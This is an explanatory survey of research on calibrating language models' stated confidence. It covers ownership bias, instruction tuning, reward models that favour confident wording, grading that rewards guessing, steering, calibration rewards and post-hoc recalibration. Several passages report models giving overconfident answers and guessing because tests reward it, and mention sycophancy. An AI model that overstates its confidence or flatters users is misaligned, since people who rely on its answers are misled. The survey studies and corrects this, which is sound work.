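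### The model's own answer and the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models directly how confident they were, using P(True), a percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Instruction-tuned models were again worse calibrated than base models on average with all three methods.

Their next experiment changed who appeared to have written the answer. In one version of the conversation, the user asks the question, the assistant's turn contains the answer, and the user then asks how confident the model is. In the other, the user's message contains the question and the answer, and the model only has to judge the answer. The researchers ran both versions for every option of every question.

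The models gave the same answer a higher score when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. The average difference was 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias and attribute it to models treating the fact that they produced an answer as evidence for it. Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, should instead raise the scores of the user's answers.

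Based on this, they propose a simple correction that needs no training. After the model answers, the system copies the answer into a new user message and asks for the confidence there. The table shows average ECEs over the six models, this time with every option scored.

| Version | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, answer shown as the model's | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
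| Tuned, answer shown as the user's | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

The effect of moving the answer to the user's message varied greatly between models. It lowered the ECE of the percentages by 0.347 for Qwen3 30B, but by only 0.020 for Llama 3.1 70B, which was not statistically significant. Average ECE also fell on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options, by between 0.063 and 0.181.

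Xiong and colleagues had tried a related idea they called self-probing, in which the model answers in one chat session and rates the answer in another. They reasoned that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own.

It is unclear how much the correction would help a support desk. The researchers inserted all four options in turn, so most of the answers labelled as the model's own were ones it would not have chosen. The effect could be smaller or larger for answers that a model did choose. The wording of the percentage and phrase prompts also changed with the stated author, using "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

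A more basic problem is that almost anything that lowers the scores will lower the ECE in this test. Only a quarter of the options are correct, so scoring every option 0.25 would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. When the answer was shown as the user's, the average Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases. Only the phrases beat the constant score, and only for three of the six models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report the AUROC, which would show whether the correction also helps tell right options from wrong ones. Their plots suggest that it might, because one cluster of wrong options scored close to 0 as the user's answers but up to 60% as the model's own.

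### Why two studies of stated confidence seem to disagree

Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than the model's probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated percentages from instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.608, against 0.220 for token probabilities. Most of this apparent conflict comes from which answers each study scored.

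Token probabilities for the four letters add up to 1, but stated scores don't have to when the model rates each option separately. Suppose a model gives every option a confidence score of 95%, and its preferred option is right 75% of the time. The ECE is 0.20 when computed on the preferred option alone, but 0.70 when computed on all four, because the three wrong options for each question also get 95%. In the experiments of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the four scores for a question added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method, when the answers were presented as the model's own. A total of 315% is an average of 79% per option, and since only a quarter of the options are correct, the ECE can't then be below 0.54.

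Tian and colleagues scored one answer per question, which the model itself had produced. Their prompts often asked for several guesses together, so the model could divide its confidence among them. Their baseline was the frequencies in ten samples, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used token probabilities. They tested mostly large commercial models on free-text questions.

The two studies also answer different questions. Tian and colleagues compared two scores from the same instruction-tuned model, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the same score to compare an instruction-tuned model with its base model. Tuning could make every kind of score worse, and stated confidence could still be the best score available from an instruction-tuned model. The evidence from Tian and colleagues is more relevant to a system that returns one answer per question. However, it dates from 2023, and even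 then stated confidence was not always better. On SciQ, Claude 1's stated percentages had an ECE of 0.265, worse than the 0.216 of its sample frequencies.

### Outcomes that are uncertain by nature

Exam questions have one right answer, so high confidence makes an accurate model look well calibrated. A model that never made a mistake would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer a score of 1. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tests whether models can express uncertainty that no amount of knowledge would remove, using records from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey.

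Their main task gives the model ten facts about a person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and asks whether the person's income was above $50,000. The score is the probability of a high income, not the probability that a chosen answer is correct. Some 30-year-old nurses earn more than $50,000 and others less, so a good score will often be far from 0 and 1. The researchers calculated the score from the probabilities of the options "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the options, and compared it with the true incomes of 160,000 people.

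Neither base nor instruction-tuned models were well calibrated. Base models were too unsure, giving most people a score near 0.5, while instruction-tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. The base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 0.07 on average, and the instruction-tuned version was overconfident by 0.22. Both had an AUROC of 0.86, so tuning made the model more confident without improving how well it ranked people. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.20 to 0.27.

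The instruction-tuned version had the higher ECE in six of the eight pairs of models. The exceptions were Mixtral 8x7B, where ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.16, and Yi 34B, where it fell from 0.25 to 0.19. For comparison, XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, had an ECE of 0.00 after training on 1.5 million census records. Base models' good calibration on MMLU therefore doesn't carry over to every task.

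Cruz and colleagues also varied how much the model knew about each person. Nobody could predict income well from place of birth and race alone, so scores based only on those facts should stay close together. Mixtral 8x7B gave less extreme scores when it had fewer facts. But across all the sets of facts, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version and from 0.16 to 0.41 for the instruction-tuned version.

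When the prompt instead asked for a numerical probability that the person earned more than $50,000, the ECE fell for nine of the ten instruction-tuned models. It fell from 0.18 to 0.08 for GPT-4o and from 0.24 to 0.05 for GPT-4o mini. This supports Tian and colleagues' finding, though the task was very different. However, ranking became slightly worse. The AUROC of GPT-4o, for instance, fell from 0.87 to 0.85.

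In an earlier version of the study, Cruz and colleagues reported that instruction-tuned Gemma 7B predicted a high income for nearly everyone, and only 37% of its predictions were correct. But its AUROC was 0.84, and choosing a new threshold with 100 labelled examples raised its accuracy to 75%. That version also reported that, among people with the same true probability of a high income, instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people, and Yi 34B scored them 0.13 lower. In base models, the difference could go the other way.

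### Languages outside the tuning data

Developers tune models mostly on conversations in English and a few other widely used languages. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, studied how this affects calibration in other languages. They tuned three small base models on public collections of example conversations and tested them on two translated versions of MMLU. One covers 42 languages with four options per question, and the other covers 29 languages with up to ten.

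On the 42-language test, tuning raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.023 to about 0.07, while accuracy rose only from 43.1% to about 44%. The ECE of Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.051 to 0.185 after tuning on one collection of conversations and to 0.317 after tuning on the other. In Yoruba, a West African language absent from the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy did not change. The higher confidence apparently carried over from tuning on other languages.

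Huang and colleagues describe the loss of calibration as consistent across languages, but their averages include one exception. On the 29-language test, tuning lowered the ECE of Mistral 7B from 0.150 to about 0.13. Low accuracy also makes some of the base models look better than they are. Before tuning, Gemma 2 2B answered only 32.6% of the four-option questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Label smoothing, which trains a model to give the correct text slightly less than full probability, prevented most of the loss of calibration. Gemma's ECE after tuning was 0.044 with label smoothing and 0.317 without it, at almost the same accuracy.

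### What confidence phrases mean

A support desk might prefer a model to write "this is probably right" instead of a percentage. The phrase is useful only if staff read it in line with how often such answers are correct. Tian and colleagues converted GPT-4's phrases into numbers in two ways. On SciQ, the ECE was 0.148 with values from the survey of people and 0.028 with values fitted to GPT-4's own record on other questions. The fitted values also lowered the ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.241 to 0.082, but brought no improvement on TriviaQA. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve hardly changed on any of the three, so fitting improved the numbers assigned to the phrases without making the phrases more useful for finding errors.

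Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, made the comparison with a much larger vocabulary. They compiled human ratings for 115 expressions from earlier psychology research, an average of 336 for each. For example, "toss-up" has a value of 0.50 and "definite" 0.99. They then prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such expressions while solving problems, and used the human values to convert the replies into scores.

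In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, these scores ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance. For GPT-4o on SciQ, they beat two common methods based on token probabilities and repeated samples. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, GPT-4o's AUROC was below 0.5, so its wrong answers tended to come with language that people would read as more confident. Duan and colleagues attribute the mixed results to models and people meaning different things by the same words. Models often use a word like "possible" when they are much more certain than a human reader would suppose. The study measured ranking, so it doesn't show how inaccurate the phrases would be as probabilities.

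Smaller models such as Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B used fewer different expressions, which gives readers little information.

Kissling and colleagues compared a model's confidence in statements such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" with its confidence when the same statements contained "possibly" or "certainly". "Possibly" usually reduced overconfidence, as its meaning suggests. "Certainly" also reduced it in two instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, so these words can change a model's confidence in ways that don't match how people use them. Openings such as "I'm 0% confident that" had weaker and less consistent effects, perhaps because such sentences are rare in training data.

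### Newer commercial models

Most of the detailed comparisons above use open models or commercial ones from 2023 and 2024. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated their test of ownership bias with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU. Presenting an answer as the model's own raised the ECE by 0.077 for P(True), 0.087 for percentages and 0.113 for phrases. The effect on percentages is about half the average for the six open models. The paper gives only these differences for GPT-5.2, so we can't tell from it how well calibrated the model is.

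The effect of tuning is even harder to measure for commercial models, because their developers rarely release the base versions. Cruz and colleagues, for example, had no base version of GPT-4o. Outside researchers can measure how overconfident such a model is, but they can't tell how much of the overconfidence tuning caused.

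## Why are instruction-tuned models overconfident, and what corrects it?

Instruction tuning tends to raise a model's confidence whether or not it was too low before. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their tuned versions on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Average stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons. For example, Llama 3.1 8B got 82.2% of the school science questions right both before and after tuning, but its stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%.

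The effect of this increase in confidence on calibration depended on how the base models' confidence compared with their accuracy. Their token probabilities were close to their accuracy, so the increase raised the ECE in all nine comparisons. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, it rose from 0.012 to 0.223. The base models' stated confidence was below their accuracy in eight of the nine cases, and tuning lowered its ECE in six. An explanation therefore has to cover both why base models' probabilities are calibrated and what in later training raises confidence.

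### Why pre-training produces calibrated probabilities

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studies how often a model's repeated replies to the same question agree. A second model first reduces each reply to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same.

Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on many questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering that probability to 0.6 would reduce its average log loss on those questions by about 0.023. Pre-training minimises this loss, so it should make such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They only partly prove that real training reaches that point.

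This adjustment also requires the model's state before the first token to reflect how likely it is to end up at each answer, because the model produces its reply one token at a time. That is plausible when the question asks for a capital city, but much less so when the model writes out a chain of reasoning first, because the answer then depends on steps it hasn't written yet. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but makes no such prediction for base models that reason first or for tuned models.

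Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues fit this theory. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, asking for a single word, a full sentence or a chain of reasoning. Only base models answering in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. The theory explains why calibration can break once models are trained for a different goal, but it doesn't predict whether scores will rise or fall.

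### Reward models that prefer confident wording

Instruction-tuned models are overconfident partly because of how developers use human ratings. Developers collect pairs of replies, record which one people prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred reply a higher score. They then use reinforcement learning, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

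Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour confidence for its own sake. They took replies from a standard test set for reward models and added a line with a random confidence score, either 7 to 10 or 0 to 3 on a ten-point scale. When two copies of a reply differed only in this line, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher number, even for replies that people had rejected. This is strong evidence that the reward models are biased towards high confidence scores.

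Its effect on the language model is harder to see in Leng and colleagues' results. They write that PPO worsens calibration, but for Llama 3 8B it lowered the ECE of stated confidence in nine of twelve comparisons. Accuracy often rose at the same time. On GSM8K, with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and the ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%. Confidence was already so close to 100% that it could rise only slightly, so the larger gain in accuracy narrowed the gap between them.

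They propose two remedies. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model to prefer a high number on replies people chose and a low number on replies people rejected. PPO-C keeps the reward model and changes the reward:

reward = r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward model's score for the reply without its confidence line, "average" is a running average of past scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A reply that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if s is 0.9 and loses 0.8 if s is 0.1. For a reply one point below average, the gain and loss are swapped.

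On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 after PPO-M and 0.046 after PPO-C. The AUROCs, in the same order, were 0.582, 0.557 and 0.584, so neither method made the scores noticeably more useful for finding errors. PPO-C also shares a fault with the absolute-difference penalty. Its reward is linear in s, so the best report for any reply likely to score above average is 1, whatever the reply's chance of being correct.

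### Preference training that concentrates probability

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs of replies, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that both methods make models favour the preferred reply too strongly. If 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, a model that matched them would put 70% of the pair's probability on A. In practice, training pushes A's share well above 70%, which researchers call preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues propose that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct. The reliability diagrams are consistent with this explanation, but they show only that the models are overconfident, which could have other causes.

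Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the finished model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using the log loss on the correct letter. If Nakkiran and colleagues are right, this should help because it brings back the kind of loss that made the base model calibrated. In four models, the ECE on similar questions fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, and accuracy rose slightly.

Xiao and colleagues chose these four models partly because they were poorly calibrated. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B, which was decently calibrated in their tests. A variant that also trains on the text of the questions raised the accuracy of their Llama model from 62% to 83%, but left an ECE of 0.090. They argue that every architecture has an accuracy above which perfect calibration is impossible, although they don't know where this limit lies.

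### Grading that rewards guessing

Even a calibrated base model makes mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise its score.

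A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and responds "I don't know" to the rest scores 70. If a second model gives the same 70 correct answers but guesses on the rest and gets six more right, it scores 76. Developers who choose models by such scores will choose the second. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench among the prominent tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want to change how these main tests are scored, because adding a few tests for made-up answers would have little influence by comparison. If a model lost three points for a wrong answer, for example, guessing would raise its expected score only when its chance of being right was above 75%.

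This explains why models answer when they are unsure, but it explains less about the confidence they attach to the answer, because a test that ignores confidence scores neither rewards nor punishes high ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, discussed below, does however find that reinforcement learning with only a right-or-wrong reward tends to harm calibration. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. The ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.344 to 0.315 on mathematics tests but rose from 0.469 to 0.515 on general ones. Together with the accuracies, these figures suggest that average confidence was already above 90% and rose by only 2 to 3 points. The model had already been tuned, and right-or-wrong rewards mostly left its existing overconfidence in place.

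### Steering stated confidence

The explanations so far concern training, but Miao and Ungar's *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (March 2026) examines the trained model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and a property such as "will answer correctly" may correspond to a direction in that space. Researchers find the direction by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the property as well as possible.

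Miao and Ungar fitted two probes. The first predicts how often the model solves a question in 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that doesn't mention confidence. The second predicts the confidence the model states when the prompt asks only for that. On new questions, the first explained up to 55% of the variance and the second up to 85%. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

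Random directions in such a large space are also nearly orthogonal, so the accuracy and confidence signals are about as unrelated as two random directions would be. A single pair of directions could miss a connection, so Miao and Ungar repeated the comparison with ten directions for each signal. The average angle was between 76 and 80 degrees, compared with 79 degrees for random sets. When they removed the ten accuracy directions from the activations, the confidence probe kept at least 96% of its predictive power.

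Miao and Ungar also report that the two signals conflict when one prompt asks for both a confidence and a solution. The signals' directions, measured as differences between average activations, had a cosine of up to +0.26 when the prompt asked for confidence alone, but as low as −0.63 when it asked for both. They attribute this to the reasoning disrupting the confidence. However, their combined prompt asks for the confidence first, and they record the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so the written reasoning can't be what reverses the relationship.

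Steering changes the activations while the model generates its reply. To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar put each question to the model with eleven instructions, from very cautious to none at all. For each question, they subtracted the average activations when the model stated low confidence from the average when it stated high confidence, and they averaged these differences over all questions. Adding a multiple of the vector to the activations raises the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowers the stated confidence. Steering could move Mistral 7B's average stated confidence on a set of mathematics problems from 64.7% down to 23.1% or up to 99.0%. Vectors built from base models also worked in the instruction-tuned versions.

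Calibration requires a different amount of steering for each question. The first probe estimates the chance that the model will solve the question, and a fitted curve gives the amount of steering that makes the model's stated confidence match this estimate on average. The model then states its confidence 50 times and the system takes the mean. The ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B. These results compare average confidence over 50 statements with average accuracy over 50 solutions, so they test whether confidence matches how hard a question is for the model. They don't show whether the method can tell a right solution from a wrong one to the same question.

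### Does the model "know" its accuracy?

The probe, which was fitted to thousands of records of success and failure, shows that a weighted sum can extract information about accuracy from the model's activations. The model itself may never use that information, so the result does not establish Miao and Ungar's conclusion that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong and only fails to report it.

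The information in the activations may also be more about the question than about the model. A long competition problem looks hard to any reader, and the activations probably reflect its length, topic and style. A useful control would be to train a probe on a different model's activations to predict the first model's accuracy. If that probe predicted accuracy equally well, there would be little reason to credit the first model with self-knowledge.

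The steering experiments show that the confidence direction affects what the model states, but they don't show that the model uses the accuracy direction. The probe supplies the target and steering makes the model write it, so the same procedure would reproduce a wrong target equally well. To show that the model uses the accuracy direction, researchers would have to change the activations along it and see, for instance, whether the model became more or less willing to answer. A support desk could also skip the steering and use the probe's estimate as its confidence score. Miao and Ungar don't report the probe's own ECE, so we can't tell whether steering improves on that estimate.

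### Training with a proper scoring rule

If ordinary rewards ignore the confidence score, a developer can add it to the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence c. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (c − z)².

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong one with a confidence of 0.2 earns −0.04. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

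p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

The best confidence to report is therefore c = p. The expected score is then p², which grows with p, so the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Guessing still improves the expected score, but only if the model reports a suitably low confidence.

*ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model with a version of the Brier score, without reinforcement learning. It applies the score to the probabilities that the model assigns to the different confidence levels it could write, and shows that this version is proper. A proper rule determines which report is best, but it doesn't guarantee that training will get the model to give that report. The paper leaves open how well the method works in complex conversations.

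Wang and colleagues found an obstacle in September 2026. They call the distribution of a model's stated confidence before reinforcement learning its confidence prior. In three reasoning models, fewer than 5% of responses to mathematics problems had a confidence below 0.5, and high values were common even for wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model actually produces. Wang and colleagues prove that the pull of training on any confidence value is at most

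(probability of producing that value) × (largest difference in expected reward between values).

If a model gives a confidence score of 0.40 only once in a thousand replies, training can barely reinforce that score, even where it is correct. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on an easier set of mathematics problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

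CalibSFT, a remedy for this overconfidence, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A response's target confidence is the average of its own score and the share of the 50 responses that are right. If 60% are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. CalibSFT then draws equal numbers of responses for every target value, so that the model trains on the whole confidence scale. For wrong responses, it trains the model only on the confidence, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate their reasoning.

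The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics tests and eight general ones. All training used mathematics problems.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
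| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Wang and colleagues describe RLCR as lowering the ECE without improving the AUROC during training, but in these test results its AUROC on mathematics is ten points above the starting model's. So RLCR does help to tell right answers from wrong ones, and CalibSFT adds to this. Both gains are smaller outside mathematics. On general questions, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE but lowered the AUROC, a decline that anyone who checked only calibration would miss.

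### Three ways to correct scores afterwards

Post-hoc recalibration adjusts a model's confidence scores without changing the model, using a function fitted on answers labeled correct or incorrect. The three standard functions differ in flexibility.

Temperature scaling divides the model's logits, the raw numbers behind its probabilities, by a single constant T:

new probability of option j = exp(logit_j / T) / Σ exp(logit_k / T)

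A T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly. For a single score s, the equivalent is to work with its log-odds, x = ln(s / (1 − s)), and compute

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−x / T)).

Platt scaling adds a second constant, so that it can shift the scores as well as stretch them:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·x + b)))

The parameters of both methods (T, or a and b) are usually the values that minimise the log loss on the marked answers. A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so it first has to be replaced by something like 99.9%.

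Isotonic regression assumes no formula for the curve. It finds the function m that minimises

Σ (m(score) − outcome)²

under the condition that m never falls as the score rises. In practice, it gives each score the share of right answers at that score, and wherever a higher score has a lower share than the one before it, it merges the two.

Suppose the support desk starts answering questions about a difficult new product and grades 1,000 of its replies. The table shows invented figures and the result each method produces from them.

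| Raw score | Replies | Share correct | Temperature (T = 3.35) | Platt (a = 0.89, b = −1.42) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 200 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

A raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.71, 0.77 or 0.80, depending on the method. The ECE on these replies falls from 0.26 to 0.14 with temperature scaling, 0.08 with Platt scaling and 0 with isotonic regression. Temperature scaling does worst here because it can't move a score across 0.5, so no temperature could bring 0.70 down to 0.45. Isotonic regression reaches 0 because it always matches the answers it was fitted to. With few marked answers, it also fits their noise, so the desk should measure the ECE on replies that weren't used for fitting.

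None of these methods reverses the order of two replies, as long as Platt's a is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties, as it does here for 0.70 and 0.85. Temperature scaling over several options keeps the model's chosen answer but can slightly reorder the scores of different questions, because each score depends on all the options. With any of these methods, a single curve treats replies with the same score alike, even if they come from different groups of questions. The desk can fit a separate curve for each group to treat them differently.

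### How the corrections hold up on new tasks

Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with their fine-tuning method on questions like those used for fitting, and then on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions not used to fit either method. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Uncorrected, similar questions | Temperature | Fine-tuning | Uncorrected, ARC-Challenge | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
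|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning was better than temperature scaling for all four models on familiar questions. On the new ones, temperature scaling was as good or better for two models but removed only an eighth of Olmo's error. A temperature that suits one set of questions may be too strong or too weak for another, and users can't tell which without grading some answers to the new questions. ARC-Challenge is a mild test because it has the same multiple-choice format. Xiao and colleagues don't report the AUROC, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning improved the ranking.

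The corrections also differ in what they require.

| Correction | Marked answers | Access to the model | Retraining | Evidence on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Yes | Token probabilities, or just the scores | No | ECE fell by 12% to 74% on ARC-Challenge |
| Platt scaling, isotonic regression | Yes | Just the scores | No | Depends on how similar the new questions are |
| PPO-M, PPO-C | No, but a reward model | Full | Yes | Lower ECE on CommonsenseQA, similar AUROC |
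| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Yes | Full | Yes | ECE fell by 43% to 83% on ARC-Challenge |
| RLCR | Yes | Full | Yes | After training on mathematics, ECE on general questions was a third lower than the untrained model's (0.312 against 0.469) and AUROC slightly higher (0.694 against 0.657) |
| Steering | Yes, for the probe | Activations | No | The vector works on other question sets, but the calibration results cover only mathematics |

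Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose showing the model its answer as if the user had written it. This method needs none of these things and can be combined with any of them.

A support desk that rents a commercial model usually can't see its activations or retrain it. The desk can label a few hundred replies as right or wrong, fit a Platt curve to the stated confidence, and refit it when the questions change. Replies with an adjusted confidence of 0.9 will then be right roughly 90% of the time, but wrong replies will be as hard to tell from right ones as before. A desk that runs an open model can train it with a reward such as RLCR's. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this also made confidence better at separating right replies from wrong ones, especially on the kind of question used in training.

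## How can a calibrated score be wrong for whole groups of questions?

Suppose the support desk's model gives every reply a score of 0.80. Of 1,000 replies, 500 are about passwords and 500 about overdraft fees. The model gets 475 of the password replies right (95%) and 325 of the overdraft replies (65%). Overall, 800 of the 1,000 replies are right, so the score matches the accuracy and the ECE is zero. A manager who relied on the score would expect 100 wrong replies in each group, but the model gets 25 password replies and 175 overdraft replies wrong.

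If the system scores every reply 0.80, the Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If it gave 0.95 to the password replies and 0.65 to the overdraft replies, the Brier score would fall to ½ × 0.95 × 0.05 + ½ × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.1375. The difference, 0.0225, is the grouping loss, which equals 0.15² because each group's accuracy is 0.15 away from the shared score. Scoring the groups separately would also raise the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.73.

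*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Every answer has a score of 0.8, and all the wrong answers confuse minutes with hours. Anyone who could recognise the questions that cause this confusion could predict every error, so the whole Brier score of 0.16 is grouping loss. If the scores had started at 0.9, recalibration could have lowered the Brier score only from 0.17 to 0.16.

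### Three parts of the Brier score

Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, split the expected loss under any proper scoring rule into three parts. For the Brier score, the derivation uses four quantities for each answer:

- S, its confidence score
- C, the share of correct answers among all answers with that score
- Q, the true probability that the answer is correct, given everything we know about the question
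- Y, the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

In the desk example, S and C are both 0.80, and Q is 0.95 or 0.65. The error of a score is the sum of three differences:

S − Y = (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y).

Squaring this gives three squares and three products, but the products average zero. For a given question, S, C and Q don't vary and Y is equal to Q on average, so any product that contains Q − Y averages zero. Among answers with the same score, S and C don't vary and Q is equal to C on average, so (S − C)(C − Q) averages zero too. Writing E for the average over all answers, we get

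E(S − Y)² = E(S − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E(Q − Y)²,

or

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

C is the average of Q among answers with the same score, so the average of (C − Q)² among them is the variance of Q. The grouping loss is this variance in the true probability Q, averaged over the scores. For the desk, the three parts are 0, 0.0225 and 0.1375. The log loss splits in the same way, with a different measure of distance in place of the squared difference.

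Kull and Flach illustrate the split with eight cases that have two features each, and a model whose score depends only on the first feature. The model gives 0.9 to four cases, of which three are positive, and 0.3 to the other four, of which two are positive. Its Brier score of 0.25 consists of a calibration loss of 0.031, a grouping loss of 0.031 and an irreducible loss of 0.188. (The paper's figures are twice as large because its version of the Brier score adds up the errors for both outcomes.) A second model gives 0.4 instead of 0.3, which is closer to the actual positive rate of 0.5. This reduces the calibration loss to 0.016 but leaves the grouping loss unchanged, because the same cases still share a score.

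This is why post-hoc recalibration can't remove grouping loss. A curve that gives different new scores to different old ones leaves the grouping loss unchanged, and a curve that merges scores can increase it. In the earlier example of the desk's new product, isotonic regression merged the scores 0.70 and 0.85, for which the shares of correct answers were 0.45 and 0.40. If those shares are the true ones, merging the scores adds 0.0003 to the grouping loss. Dey and colleagues prove that the best correction that keeps the order of the scores is perfectly calibrated but still has the original grouping loss, plus whatever such merging adds.

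### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Kull and Flach call the sum of the calibration loss and the grouping loss the epistemic loss. Epistemic uncertainty is what a better model could remove using the same information. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for the best possible model and causes the irreducible loss.

In the talk *Uncertainty in the LLM era*, Varoquaux (2025) gives examples of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. No language model, however large, can know which shirt he is wearing today, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. But a model should know Einstein's birth date, so if it is unsure, the uncertainty is epistemic and a larger model may help. The distinction matters for a cascade because each escalated question uses more compute.

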